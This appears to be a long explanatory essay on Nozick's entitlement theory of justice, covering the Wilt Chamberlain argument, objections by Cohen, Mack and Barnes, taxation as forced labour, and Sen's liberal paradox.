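The philosopher G. A. Cohen exploits the same gap with an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A rolling pin rolls out of one man's kitchen and down the hill into another's, and the second man honestly mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, so if a just step is any step free of injustice, the second man now owns the rolling pin. According to the encyclopedia, Cohen misreads the theory, because a transfer must wrong nobody and also give the new holder a title. But the entry acknowledges that Nozick explains very little about what gives some transfers this power.

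### The same shares with two different pasts

An end-state principle judges a distribution only by who has how much, not by how they came to have it. Suppose the shares of 30, 14 and 12 in the first section's table are sums of money held by Nadia, Omar and Pia, who began with 16, 20 and 20. In one history, Nadia builds furniture and sells some to Omar for 6 and some to Pia for 8. In the other, she robs them of the same amounts.

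These histories get the same score on all three simple objectives, which use only the final figures. The scores would also stay the same if an official made Nadia and Pia exchange their money. Nadia would have 12 and Pia 30, but the sum would still be 56, the gap 18 and the smallest share 12. Nozick calls such distributions structurally identical, and an end-state principle must count them as equally just. After the sale, however, the swap would wrong Nadia. After the robbery, it would leave Pia with 10 more than she had before the robbery and would not return the 6 that Omar lost.

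After the robbery, justice seems to require Nadia to return the money, which restores 16, 20 and 20. Equality and maximin both favour this, but they favour it just as much after the sale, when it would mean refunding the customers and letting them keep the furniture. A planner who maximises the sum has no reason to return stolen money, because returning it leaves the sum unchanged. A planner who measured well-being could also count the buyers' enjoyment of the furniture, and would then prefer the sale to the robbery. But if the victims happened to inherit enough to make up the difference, the figures would match again, even though Nadia had stolen the money.

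The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example with three possible distributions among three people:

- 4, 22 and 13, when the first person is the second's slave and the third is the overseer;
- 12, 10 and 9, when the other two can exploit the first person like a slave for only one week a month;
- 20, 8 and 8, when the first person is free.

Full slavery produces the highest total, and maximin selects partial slavery. Rawls's complete theory avoids both results by putting equal liberty first. But the example shows that he relies heavily on that ordering, and that we can learn little from the figures alone.

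Nozick adds that most people already accept that history matters. To decide whether prisoners' shares are just, people ask whether the prisoners committed crimes. A socialist who thinks that workers are entitled to what they produce would object if idle owners received the workers' proper share and the workers received the owners'. Records of people's earlier shares would help only if they also showed how people got those shares.

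### Merit, I.Q. scores and patterns

A historical principle allows people's past actions or circumstances to affect who should hold what. A patterned principle makes shares vary with some natural feature, such as merit or need, or with a combination of such features. Nozick later extends the word "patterned" to end-state designs, but the narrower meaning makes the differences easier to see:

| Principle | Information needed besides the shares | Historical? | Patterned in the narrow sense? |
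|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | None | No | No |
| Maximin | None | No | No |
| Shares by I.Q. score | Each person's score | No | Yes |
| Reward by moral merit | What each person has done | Yes | Yes |
| Entitlement | How each holding arose | Yes | No |

Reward by merit is historical because people earn merit by what they do, and patterned because their shares must rise with their merit. If Pia is the most virtuous of the three, a society in which Nadia has 30 and Pia 12 is unjust under this principle, even if Nadia earned every penny by selling furniture. It is just under the entitlement theory. Distribution by I.Q. score requires no knowledge of the past, but we must know which person has which share. Swapping Nadia's and Pia's money could therefore violate it, although the swap would make no difference under equality or maximin.

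No single feature explains the holdings that the entitlement theory allows, because some people earn wages while others win bets, inherit houses, receive gifts or find things. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that people in a free society are paid according to the benefits others think they provide. Nozick agrees that this explains much of the distribution, but says that inheritance and charity do not fit it. He also admits that defending the theory would be less comfortable if people usually chose whom to pay at random. His distinction between patterned and unpatterned principles is somewhat loose, since he has no general test for which features are natural, and one could invent an artificial feature to match any set of holdings.

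### Choosing grades behind a veil

Nozick's best-known objection to patterned principles of distribution is that free exchange tends to disturb the patterns. He also objects that the parties in the original position do not know who made or bought anything, so they have to treat all goods as if they were manna from heaven. He accepts that people unable to threaten each other might agree to the difference principle if goods fell from the sky in amounts that depended on how they agreed to share them. But people make most goods, and he thinks that making something can give a person a claim to it.

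Nozick imagines students who have taken their examinations but do not know their grades, and who must agree how to divide the total. Suppose three students earned 90, 70 and 50. If they must assign a grade to each person, they will probably choose 70 for everyone. If the total depended on how they divided it, they might make the lowest grade as high as possible, which is maximin.

It is much harder to see why self-interested students would agree to have an impartial examiner grade each paper. Nozick compares this rule with one that reverses the ranking, so that whoever earned the lowest grade gets the highest. Students who have no idea how well they did face the same chances of 90, 70 and 50 under either rule. They also cannot appeal to the fairness of the examiner's rule, since Rawls does not let the parties appeal to ideas of justice. Because the parties compare rules only by what they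 expect to receive, Nozick concludes that their fundamental principles must be end-state principles.

The example depends partly on timing, because the students have already finished studying and their choice cannot affect how hard they work. If they chose the rule at the start of term, they would see that the reverse rule rewards failure. Rawls's parties choose rules for work not yet done, and they know how incentives work, so they have good reason to let people keep much of what they earn. Nozick would answer that this confirms his point, because the parties adopt a historical rule only for its results. He thinks such reasoning yields only approximations to true entitlements, and supports even those for the wrong reasons.

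Rawls wrote little in direct reply to Nozick. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Later Rawls's Critique of Libertarianism* finds only one direct discussion of libertarianism in *Political Liberalism*, in a lecture on the basic structure. Rawls's main answer builds on his account of legitimate expectations, in which entitlements arise under institutions that the principles of justice have already shaped. "Entitlements are earned, and honored as the public system declares," he writes, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

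So Rawls can distinguish Nadia's two histories. His courts would return the stolen money but leave the sale alone, apart from any tax the law had already imposed. Grades also fit his view well. A student is entitled to a 90 only because a university set an examination and published rules for marking it. People still choosing a marking scheme cannot appeal to the grades that one of the schemes would entitle them to.

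This reply works for grades, which cannot exist without an institution, but it does not show that the same is true of furniture or food. Nozick's ten Crusoes seem to own what they produce on their islands without any public rules. Nozick concludes only that if a historical principle is fundamental, then Rawls's theory is wrong. He grants in a footnote that it is hard to say which side begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether a claim based on history is a fair consideration or an attempt to tailor the rules to one's own advantage.

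Fried (2011), in *The Unwritten Theory of Justice*, asks why an agreement made without the veil of ignorance, between people who know what they own, should carry any moral weight if nobody has asked how they got it. A thief who bargains with stolen money gets better terms than an honest person with nothing. Libertarians who want people to bargain without a veil therefore need a theory of just holdings first.

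### How someone becomes the first owner

If the first person to claim a field had no right to it, on Nozick's definition nobody who later buys it has a right to it, even if they buy it in good faith. Locke held that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it, but Nozick raises difficulties for this view. If an astronaut clears a patch of ground on Mars, it is unclear whether he owns the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Somebody who builds a fence around a territory has worked only on the fence and the ground beneath it. And if you pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, you seem to lose the juice rather than gain the sea.

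Labour might instead create ownership by making things more valuable. Nozick asks why the worker should then own the whole object and not just the added value. He answers in a single sentence that nobody has devised a workable scheme for limiting ownership to the added value. Vallentyne sees no difficulty in principle, because the owner could keep the whole object and pay other people the market value of the unimproved resource. Suppose land would rent for 40 a year bare and 100 with an orchard planted on it. The owner would pay 40 and keep 60. Such payments would allow a tax on natural resources within an entitlement theory. They might not raise much, since Nozick cites an estimate that land rent and raw materials provide at most 5 per cent of US national income. But the estimate does not cover present wealth that came from such income in the past.

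Vallentyne would also drop the labour requirement and let people acquire unowned things by publicly claiming a definite set of them. This solves the problem of boundaries, but it would let someone claim a whole valley in an afternoon. The main limit on ownership is then what people must leave for others.

### Enough and as good

Locke allowed people to take things from the common stock if they left "enough and as good" for others, a condition now known as the Lockean proviso. Read strictly, it may rule out private property altogether. Suppose Zoe is the first person to find no land left to claim. Yusuf, who took the last plot, made her worse off, so he had no right to it. But then whoever claimed land just before Yusuf left him nothing he could rightfully take, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first owner.

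Nozick escapes this regress by weakening the proviso. People may complain if they can no longer use something they used freely before, but not merely because they have lost the chance to own it. An owner can meet that complaint by compensating them, and the general benefits of private property may be enough compensation. Vallentyne takes the test to be whether anyone is worse off than if the thing had remained unowned.

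The baseline in Nozick's proviso is very low. Suppose Ines gets 5 a day by fishing in an unowned lake. Jonas claims the lake, organises the fishing, pays Ines 6 a day to work for him and keeps 50. She is better off than before, so she has no complaint under the weak proviso, even if she could have organised the fishing just as well and Jonas merely arrived first. Nozick admits that the choice of baseline needs more investigation than he gives it. He still concludes that violations of the proviso will occur only in catastrophes or on desert islands, because an economy with private property produces so much more than one without it. Rawls thought that nobody could know how people would fare in a state of nature, and that knowing this would not matter.

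Vallentyne explains that other libertarians set different limits on appropriation. Some impose no proviso, so Jonas could keep Ines away from the lake. Left-libertarians, who combine self-ownership with an equal claim to natural resources, would require Jonas to leave much more for others or to pay for much more of what he takes. One version requires him to leave enough for others to have equally valuable shares. Another requires him to leave enough for them to have equally good opportunities for well-being, which means more for people with poorer prospects. Vallentyne thinks the weak proviso is necessary but arguably not sufficient. A theory based only on how holdings arose can therefore still require the rich to give up a great deal.

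The proviso still applies after the first acquisition. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though he did nothing wrong. Nozick says this does not turn the proviso into an end-state principle, because it concerns one particular way that owning something can harm others. A researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, since people who need it are no worse off than if the researcher had never used the chemicals.

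The water hole example complicates the comparison with logic, because a well drying up elsewhere can limit the rights that come with a just title but cannot make true premises false. What an owner may do therefore depends on other people's present situation as well as the history of the title.

### Holdings with an unjust past

Someone who stole your goat yesterday should return it today, but it is much harder to say what anyone owes for a theft two hundred years ago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the history of almost all existing holdings includes plunder, fraud or other unjust coercion. Nozick suggests estimating what people would have held if the injustice had never happened, using expected values where several outcomes were possible.

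Suppose someone's great-grandfather stole a family's field. Without the theft, the family might have kept the field and would now have 100, or might have sold it early and would now have 20. If these outcomes were equally likely, the expected value is 60, which the family would not have had in either case. The estimate also depends on many guesses about what dead people would have done. And the present owner may have bought the field honestly from someone who knew nothing about the theft.

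Where records are poor, Nozick considers a rough rule. It assumes that victims of injustice usually end up worse off than they would have been, and that the worst-off group is the most likely to contain victims of the gravest injustices or their descendants. Society might then approximate rectification by making that group as well off as possible, which is the aim of Rawls's difference principle. Nozick says that this example may well be implausible and that introducing socialism "as the punishment for our sins" would go too far. But he accepts that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state in the short run. He also says that nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless rectification clearly could not justify it.

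Nozick and Rawls could support the same tax for some time, but they would disagree about its purpose and when it should end. Nozick would end it once people had paid what they owed for past wrongs, whereas Rawls would apply the difference principle for as long as the society lasts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people should perhaps leave an old injustice alone when they lack the information to correct it. This may be sensible, because taking property from the wrong person would be a new injustice, but it does not entitle the present owners to what they hold. Under rule 3 and the principle of rectification, only a just history or a proper correction can do that. Nozick's theory therefore gives much weaker support to existing property than to property in the wholly just world for which he wrote his definition.

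## The Wilt Chamberlain argument against patterns

Nozick's best-known argument against patterned principles starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks just, which he calls D1. D1 might give everyone equal shares, or shares that vary with merit. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every ticket to his team's home games. Spectators cheerfully drop the money into a box with his name on it because they think the game is worth the full price. Over the season a million people come, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Society has moved to a new distribution, D2. Nozick asks whether D2 is unjust and, if so, why.

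Sanchez (2011), in *What's Really Wrong with the Wilt Chamberlain Argument?*, notes that the $250,000 in Nozick's example was Chamberlain's actual salary at the Los Angeles Lakers and made him the highest-paid professional in any sport. He suspects that Nozick chose Chamberlain because many people thought such pay outrageous.

Suppose, for example, that D1 is an equal distribution in which Chamberlain and a million spectators have $10,000 each. Each spectator then attends one game, and 25 cents of the ticket price goes to Chamberlain. If we ignore the rest of the ticket price, each spectator has $9,999.75 under D2 and Chamberlain has $260,000.

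Nozick makes two claims about this case. One is that D2 is just because D1 was just and so was every step from it:

1. D1 is just, so everyone is entitled to what they hold in it.
2. People who are entitled to something may exchange it or give it away.
3. The spectators freely exchange 25 cents each for the chance to watch Chamberlain.
4. Nobody else loses anything to which they were entitled.
5. So D2 is just, even though it does not fit the pattern.

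Nozick also claims that nobody can maintain a pattern "without continuous interference with people's lives". A government that wanted to keep D1 would have to stop the spectators from paying or take the money back. It could not rely on people to keep to the pattern voluntarily, because they would all have to want it more than anything else, know which of their actions would upset it, and coordinate with millions of strangers.

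The claim about interference does little by itself to persuade someone who cares more about equality than about the freedom to pay basketball players. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia: The Aftershock*, the libertarian philosopher Eric Mack (2024) calls that version of the argument "pretty unimpressive". He thinks the real problem is internal to patterned theories, which treat people's holdings as just and then treat what people peacefully do with them as wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hillel Steiner's remark that such theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

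### What the spectators agreed to

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, first published in 1977, G. A. Cohen questions whether free exchange guarantees a just result. Each spectator knows that a ticket costs 25 cents extra but may not have thought about what happens when a million people pay it. Chamberlain then has far more money than anyone else, which can give him power over other people. Some spectators might have stayed at home if they had foreseen this.

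Nozick could answer that buyers rarely know what sellers will do with their money, and that this does not make ordinary sales invalid. If a baker spends the week's takings on a campaign his customers hate, the money was still his to spend. But Cohen does not have to show that the ticket sales are invalid, because agreeing to buy a ticket is not the same as agreeing to D2.

Even a spectator who foresees everything has little reason to stay at home, since Chamberlain would still get $249,999.75. The same person could sensibly buy a ticket and also vote for a tax on very large incomes. Sanchez, who is sympathetic to Nozick, makes a similar point about pollution. Suppose no single factory's emissions perceptibly affect the air, but thousands of factories together cause an ecological disaster. Their owners may act wrongly by carrying on without agreeing limits, although each can say that one factory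 does no harm. A libertarian can still deny that inequality harms anyone as pollution does, but this needs a separate argument, because actions that are harmless individually can be harmful together.

### People who never bought a ticket

Nozick says that third parties have no complaint because they still have their legitimate shares. Cohen replies that what people can do with their shares depends partly on what others have. Suppose several families with $10,000 each want the only plot of land beside a lake, and Chamberlain's earnings let him bid $50,000 for it. The families have as much money as before, but they no longer have a chance of getting the land. If he went on to buy the local newspaper and most of the houses, many people would depend on his decisions, including children born after he earned the money. A limit on Chamberlain's wealth restricts what he can do but may leave other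 people freer, which is why Cohen subtitled his essay "How Patterns Preserve Liberty".

Nozick acknowledges in a footnote that an exchange between two people can change a third person's options, but he asks whether it would matter if the two had separately used their holdings to the same effect. This question has some force in the case of the lake, since a group of spectators could have pooled their money and outbid the families. It has less force against Cohen's worry about power, because a million people with 25 cents each do not decide together what a newspaper prints. Nozick also says he cannot understand how a third party's envy could support a claim of justice, but Cohen's objection does not depend on envy.

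One season of basketball may be harmless even if a whole economy of such transactions is not. Rodgers and Rodgers (2017), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux*, discuss a version of this objection by Gordon Barnes, who follows Nagel in stressing that principles of justice must govern whole societies over long periods. Barnes argues that many innocent exchanges could eventually produce extreme inequality and serious harm. Mack had asked why we should expect the side effects of large fortunes to be bad overall. Barnes answers that this is an empirical question, and that Mack gives no evidence for his more hopeful view.

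Rodgers and Rodgers defend Nozick by pointing to his proviso, which would stop someone from buying up all the drinkable water even if every seller agreed. Mack also has a proviso, which forbids people to use their property in ways that severely impair others' ability to use their talents, even without touching them. Both philosophers therefore take the consequences of free exchange into account.

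However, this defence concedes part of Cohen's point, since it allows the cumulative result of innocent steps to limit what owners may do. It still does not go as far as Cohen wants, because the proviso's baseline is so low. A woman whose employer owns every house in town has no complaint under the proviso if she lives better than she would by foraging. Cohen thinks she may have one, because her employer has so much power over her. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for a single season but much less so for fortunes that grow and pass down through generations.

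### What D1 gives people

Thomas Nagel reviewed Nozick's book in 1975 in "Libertarianism Without Foundations". According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*, he complained that Nozick begins from an "unargued premise" about individual rights. This complaint bears on premise 2. Someone who favours equal shares need not think that D1 gives people full ownership of their shares, including the right to pass them on untaxed to anyone. If the spectators never had that right over their 25 cents, they could not transfer it to Chamberlain, just as tenants who sublet a flat cannot give the new occupant more rights than their own lease contains.

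Sanchez uses the example of a yoga studio to show how a share can differ from a set of possessions. If everyone in the studio is entitled to an equal share of the floor, each person's space shrinks when more people arrive and grows when the owner extends the room. Nobody has taken anyone's floor, because nobody had a right to particular floorboards. A theory of equal shares can treat wealth the same way. When a child is born, other people may owe the child a share, even though having a baby is not an injustice and they have done nothing wrong.

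Nozick asks what D1 was for "if not to do something with". This is a good reply to anyone who would fix people's holdings and forbid all trade, because holding $10,000 that you may never spend is not much better than having nothing. But there are many possibilities between forbidding all trade and full ownership. The spectators can choose between basketball, cinema and chocolate bars even if the seller has to pay tax on what they spend.

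Gifts are a harder case for believers in strict patterns. Under exactly equal shares, a father may spend his money on a holiday for himself, but if he gives it to his daughter, she will have more than her share. Nozick calls this "individualism with a vengeance". He complains that theories of distributive justice focus on who should receive things, such as whether children may inherit, and ignore people's right to give them, including parents' right to bequeath. A more moderate theory can allow the father's gift but tax it if it is large, which respects part of what he wants to do. Premise 2 was supposed to settle whether he has a right to do all of it.

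### A tax known in advance

The difference principle governs the basic structure, so Rawls does not propose to restore a favoured distribution after each game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this reply with a 70 per cent tax on Chamberlain's $250,000, which raises $175,000 and leaves him $75,000. If the government divided the tax equally among the million spectators, each would get back 17.5 of the 25 cents they paid him, and so would have paid only 7.5 cents extra to see him play. If the money went instead to the thousand poorest people in the country, each would get $175.

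This tax does not break a promise, because Chamberlain had no legal assurance that he could keep the full $250,000. He signed his contract under the published rate, and the spectators could have looked it up too. Rawls says that under such a system there are no "unannounced and unpredictable interferences with citizens' expectations and acquisitions".

Rodgers and Rodgers point out that anyone who accepts both D1 and the after-tax distribution as just has to admit that more than one distribution can satisfy a principle of justice. Rawls can readily agree, since he wants the economy to work by pure procedural justice. On this point he is closer to Nozick than to someone who wants equal shares at all times.

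Nozick partly anticipates the reply in another footnote. He says that a theory with elements of pure procedural justice might accept his argument "if kept in its proper place", against a background of suitable institutions. He adds that if those institutions did not arise from people's voluntary actions, someone has to justify the constraints they impose. Rawls agrees, and offers the original position as the justification. The dispute is then about whether that justification succeeds, which the basketball example does not help to decide.

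Commenting on Sanchez's post, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski observed that needing a system of taxation sounds much less damning than needing to interfere constantly with people's liberty. Sanchez notes that Nozick's minimal state would also interfere continuously, because its police would always be enforcing property rights. The comparison is not exact, because the police act against thieves and Chamberlain has done nothing wrong, but it shows that continuous interference can be just.

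Nozick also asks why the state should let people keep what they receive, even briefly, if it is going to take it back. In practice it often does not, since many employers deduct income tax before they pay wages. This makes the tax easier to foresee, because workers never count on the money.

### When the best rules keep changing

Mack doubts that Rawls can keep his promise of predictable rules. His essay describes a society with three income groups, whose officials have designed taxes and subsidies to do as much as possible for the poorest. Events then move as follows:

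| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officials' plan | $32,000 | $34,000 | $70,000 |
| After B builds a cabin and sells it to C | $32,000 | $49,000 | $80,000 |
| The revised plan | $35,000 | $43,000 | $74,000 |
| After more unplanned trade | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| The next revision | $33,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |

B spends $25,000 of the planned income on land and materials for a cabin, puts in evening work that costs B a further $5,000, and sells the cabin to C for $70,000. C would not part with it for less than $80,000. Both have gained and A has lost nothing. But the officials now see that a tax on such windfalls could raise A's income to $35,000, so they have to call the distribution after the sale unjust. When people trade again, the revised plan fails too. Mack calls this a "bait-and-switch operation" because people receive holdings in the name of justice and lose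 part of them when officials next apply the principle.

In the example, the difference principle is an annual target for particular incomes. Rawls applies it to what representative groups can expect over a lifetime, as Mack acknowledges in a note. A permanent tax on profits from property would have covered B's cabin without a new rule, and B would have known about the tax before buying the timber. Unplanned trade alone therefore does not force a government to revise its laws.

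Mack gives a stronger version of the objection in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick. People's preferences, skills and opportunities change unpredictably, and so do the laws that would do most for the worst off. If a tax of 70 per cent is best this year, 60 or 80 per cent may be best in a few years. Rawls himself writes that "adjustments in the basic structure are always necessary". A government that must always make the worst off as well off as possible will therefore keep changing the terms on which people have trained, saved and signed contracts. This can happen even if nobody trades. In an example of Mack's that Rodgers and Rodgers borrow, some people save while their neighbours spend everything, and the savers may then find that part of their savings belongs to the neighbours.

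Rawls can answer part of this objection by requiring that tax changes apply only to future income. If the tax rate rises to 80 per cent next season, Chamberlain keeps his $75,000 from this season and can decide whether another is worth $50,000 to him. But someone who relied on the old rate when turning down a different career ten years ago cannot make that choice again.

Barnes replies that no theory can tell people exactly what they will have. A new machine can suddenly make a skill worthless, and a libertarian state would not compensate the people who spent years learning it. Both sides can make a general promise: the libertarian can promise people whatever others freely pay them, and the follower of a pattern can promise them whatever share best fits the pattern. Barnes doubts that it is reasonable, at any level of detail, to demand a promise that only the libertarian can keep.

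He is right about the amounts people will receive, but Mack's complaint also concerns the rules. In a free market prices change while the rules of ownership stay mostly the same, so a worker whose wages fall still knows what share of them the state will take. Under a principle that always requires the best available rules, that share can change too. Rawls could reduce the problem by counting reliable expectations among the benefits to the worst off, who also need to plan their lives and who gain from other people's investments. A government might then review its tax rates every ten years and accept that in some years the poorest will have slightly less than they could have had. Mack's objection has much less force against that policy than against constant revision, but Rawls could no longer say that the worst off always have as much as any set of rules could give them.

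### How strict a pattern has to be

*Nozick on Justice*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes, observes that the Chamberlain argument is forceful because it would be intolerable to forbid people to pay to watch basketball. A very strict egalitarian might have to forbid Chamberlain from earning more than others, but most patterns are more accommodating. Much depends on exactly how the pattern is stated. Truly equal educational opportunity, for example, would require a great deal of interference with families, while a minimum standard for public schools would require much less.

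Starting from D1, the first ticket sale breaks exact equality, leaving the buyer with $9,999.75 and Chamberlain with $10,000.25. A rule that nobody may have more than twenty times as much as the poorest person would hold until he had sold about 760,000 tickets. A guaranteed minimum of $9,000 would hold all season, because a spectator would have to pay Chamberlain's 25 cents more than 4,000 times to fall below it.

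Nozick admits that the claim that free exchange threatens every pattern is perhaps "a bit too strong". Pareto-optimality, a very weak pattern, may be an exception. It holds when nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Voluntary trade tends to bring a society closer to this, although new opportunities for trade keep appearing, as when Chamberlain grows up and begins to play. Nozick conjectures that every pattern is either unstable or one that the entitlement theory already satisfies. He says a theorem would be better, but does not prove one.

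The $9,000 minimum is unstable in Nozick's sense, because people can fall below it through gambling, generosity or bad bargains. The state would then have to tax others to help them. But this interferes much less with people's lives than keeping everyone equal would. Nobody has to ask permission to attend a game, and Chamberlain can still become much richer than his neighbours. So patterns that need upkeep can differ in how much they restrict liberty.

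Nozick's argument is strongest against principles that taxation alone cannot enforce. He imagines a socialist society in which he melts down some of his possessions, builds a machine from them, and gives a weekly philosophy lecture to anyone who will turn the handle. He trades the machine's products for other things, and some people want to leave their jobs in socialist industry to work in this private sector. If the society bans private ownership of the means of production, taxing his profits won't be enough, because he would still own the machine. The society would have to "forbid capitalist acts between consenting adults". A socialist may still think the ban worthwhile, but it restricts what people can do with things they received under socialism.

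The argument is therefore strong against a rule that fixes everyone's exact share and that officials enforce after every exchange, but weak against a guaranteed minimum funded by taxes that people know about years ahead. The difference principle falls between these, and is more vulnerable the more often the government revises the rules to satisfy it.

### Taxation and forced labour

Nozick has another objection, which does not depend on patterns being unstable and would apply even to a low tax that never changed. He argues that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". Taking what someone earns in five hours, he says, is like making that person work five hours for other people's purposes. Most people who favour redistribution would object to forcing unemployed hippies, or everyone for five extra hours a week, to work for the needy. Nozick asks why they do not object to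 taking five hours' wages. He is unsure whether such taxation is a kind of forced labour or only closely resembles it.

Taxpayers, unlike people assigned a task, can choose their work. Nozick replies that forced labour comes in degrees, and that a system which let people choose from a list of tasks would still be forced labour. People could also avoid the tax by earning only what they need to live on, but he thinks they are still being forced, because the state deliberately uses threats to limit their options to paying tax or living at bare subsistence.

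Nozick also questions whether it is fair to tax earnings to help the needy. In his example, one man loves sunsets, which cost nothing, and another loves films and has to work extra hours to pay for tickets. The state taxes the film lover's extra earnings but takes none of the other man's free time. Nozick asks why the state may seize the goods that someone gave up leisure to get if it may not seize leisure for the same purpose.

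A defender of the tax can answer that the film lover's wages depend on laws, markets and other people's work in a way that watching a sunset does not. Taking part of someone's money is also much less intrusive than telling them how to spend an evening. A tax on free time would in effect tax potential earnings, with the same threat to free choice of occupation as before. These points give a reason beyond administrative convenience for treating the two men differently, though they do not show that the income tax treats them perfectly fairly.

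Nozick develops the comparison into a claim about ownership. He says that owning something mainly means having the right to decide what happens to it, within limits that protect other people. He may leave his knife where he likes, for example, but not in your chest. If others have an enforceable claim to part of what you produce, he argues, they decide which purposes some of your work will serve, which makes them "a part-owner of you". Mack makes the same point in terms of self-ownership, and includes people's time, alertness and perseverance as well as their labour.

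But a claim on someone's income gives the holder few of an owner's powers. The state that taxes Chamberlain cannot sell him, choose his team or make him play. Parents have to support their children, and courts can take the money from their wages, but no one thinks that children part-own their parents. Nozick might say that parents take on this duty voluntarily. That could explain why the children's claim is legitimate, but not why a claim on wages would count as ownership in Chamberlain's case and not in the parents' case.

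People can also leave a country, whereas slaves cannot leave their owners. Nozick asks why people may emigrate purely to avoid paying for the needy, if helping them matters enough that no one who stays may opt out. The best answer is probably that the duty falls on people who live under the same institutions, and emigrants no longer do. However, emigrants may want to take their wealth with them. Mises Daily explains that Nagel would not accept that all of it is theirs, because he denies that people have property rights independent of society.

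Pomona College's lecturer asks how Nozick can object to taxes when his own state would need money for the police. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Nozick's minimal state does not tax anyone. Like a business that sells protection, it charges its paying customers more so that it can give free or cheaper protection to people it has stopped from enforcing their rights in their own way. The entry also suggests that Nozick could have argued more simply that the state may tax people without their consent if they would otherwise benefit for free from policing their neighbours pay for, provided that the protection they receive makes up for what they lose.

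If a tax can be permissible because it leaves the taxpayer no worse off, then taking the earnings of five hours' work is not always like forcing someone to work for five hours, and the forced-labour argument is weaker. The state could use the same reasoning to justify taxes for roads and public health. That reasoning would not obviously justify the tax on Chamberlain, since he may well lose more than he gets back.

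Whether that tax wrongs him depends on what rights people have, as the Pomona lecturer also says. If people have a right to keep everything they earn, the tax violates it, but if children have a right to an education that their parents cannot afford, a tax that pays for it helps to secure that right. Nozick takes much of his account of rights from Locke, but Locke thought that charity gives people in extreme want "a title to so much out of another's plenty" as will relieve it. On that view, Chamberlain never had a right to keep all of his $250,000 while others starved. That would justify a tax for famine relief, although the difference principle requires much more than that.

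## Rights as limits on a social ranking

If people have some rights that a society may not override, even rights much more limited than those Nozick claims for Chamberlain, then anyone who ranks whole states of society has to decide how those rights affect the ranking. It seems natural to let each right settle a small part of it. For example, if a woman has the right to choose the colour of her bedroom walls and prefers pink, a society where they are pink would rank above an otherwise identical one where they are white.

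The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen showed that this approach can fail even when people have very few rights. As Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), no method of social choice can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works whatever preferences people have.
- It never chooses an option if everyone prefers another one that is available. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
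- It lets each of at least two people decide between one pair of options, whatever anyone else wants.

### How two rights produce a cycle

Nozick presents the proof with two people and four options. A ranks the options W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and B ranks them Y, Z, W, X. A has the right to decide between X and Y, and B has the right to decide between Z and W. The social ranking then goes as follows:

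1. Both people prefer W to X, so W ranks above X.
2. A prefers X to Y and has the right to decide between them, so X ranks above Y.
3. Both people prefer Y to Z, so Y ranks above Z.
4. B prefers Z to W and has the right to decide between them, so Z ranks above W.

The ranking is circular, so no option comes first. A planner who picks W overrides B's right, and one who picks Y overrides A's. Picking X or Z respects both rights but gives A and B an option they both like less than another.

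In *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, Suzumura (2007) discusses Sen's example of two men and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One man, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other, more lascivious man have it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If each man may decide whether he reads the book, the social ranking must place "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it" to respect the prude's right, and "the other man reads it" above "nobody reads it" to respect the other man's. But both men would rather the prude read it than the other man, and ranking those two outcomes as they both prefer completes a cycle. The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, respecting their rights would also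 give them what they wanted.

### Removing options before ranking the rest

Nozick thinks Sen is wrong to treat a right to choose between two options as a right to fix their order in a social ranking. If Nozick has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, society should not rank the options in which he lives in New York. Society may rank all the options beforehand, but it must then choose the highest-ranked one that nobody has ruled out by exercising a right.

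In the example, A chooses X over Y, which removes Y, and B chooses Z over W, which removes W. Society can then choose between X and Z by whatever method it uses for such decisions. This avoids the cycle, because rights no longer rank one option above another. But A and B both prefer W to X and Y to Z, so whichever option society picks, both will like it less than one that a right removed. Nozick points out that a rival proposal has this kind of result, but does not mention that his own does too.

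He also considers letting society choose first and people exercise their rights afterwards. If society has settled on the highest-ranked option, there may be nothing left for anyone to decide. If that option does leave people some choices, they may use them to turn it into a different one, as the spectators did in the Chamberlain case, unless somebody stops them.

Nozick's solution needs a precise account of which outcomes a right removes. Suppose two neighbours can each paint their walls pink or white, and one wants their walls to match while the other wants them to differ. Whatever colours they choose, one of them would prefer to have chosen differently. If the right to choose one's wall colour removed every combination that its holder would want to change by choosing differently, none of the four combinations would remain. The philosopher Allan Gibbard used a conflict of this form to prove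 that such rights can contradict each other even without the Pareto principle.

Suzumura and others avoid the contradiction by describing rights as permitted actions. Each neighbour may paint their own walls either colour, and neither may stop the other. One of them will be disappointed, but neither will have wronged the other. Similarly, Nozick may live in either state, and nobody may force him to move. This seems closer to what Nozick meant, and Ungureanu argues that Sen's framework cannot represent Nozick's constraints at all.

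Even so, people who exercise their rights can end up with one outcome when they would both prefer another. Suppose the prude and the other man each own a copy of the novel. From best to worst, the prude's ranking is that neither reads it, only he does, only the other man does, and both do. The other man's ranking is that both read it, only the prude does, only he himself does, and neither does. The prude prefers not to read his copy whatever the other man does, and the other man prefers to read his whatever the prude does. So only the other man reads the book, although both would have preferred that only the prude read it. Suzumura and two colleagues conjectured that Sen's problem "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual right". According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict can also arise among people who conceptualise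 the same events differently.

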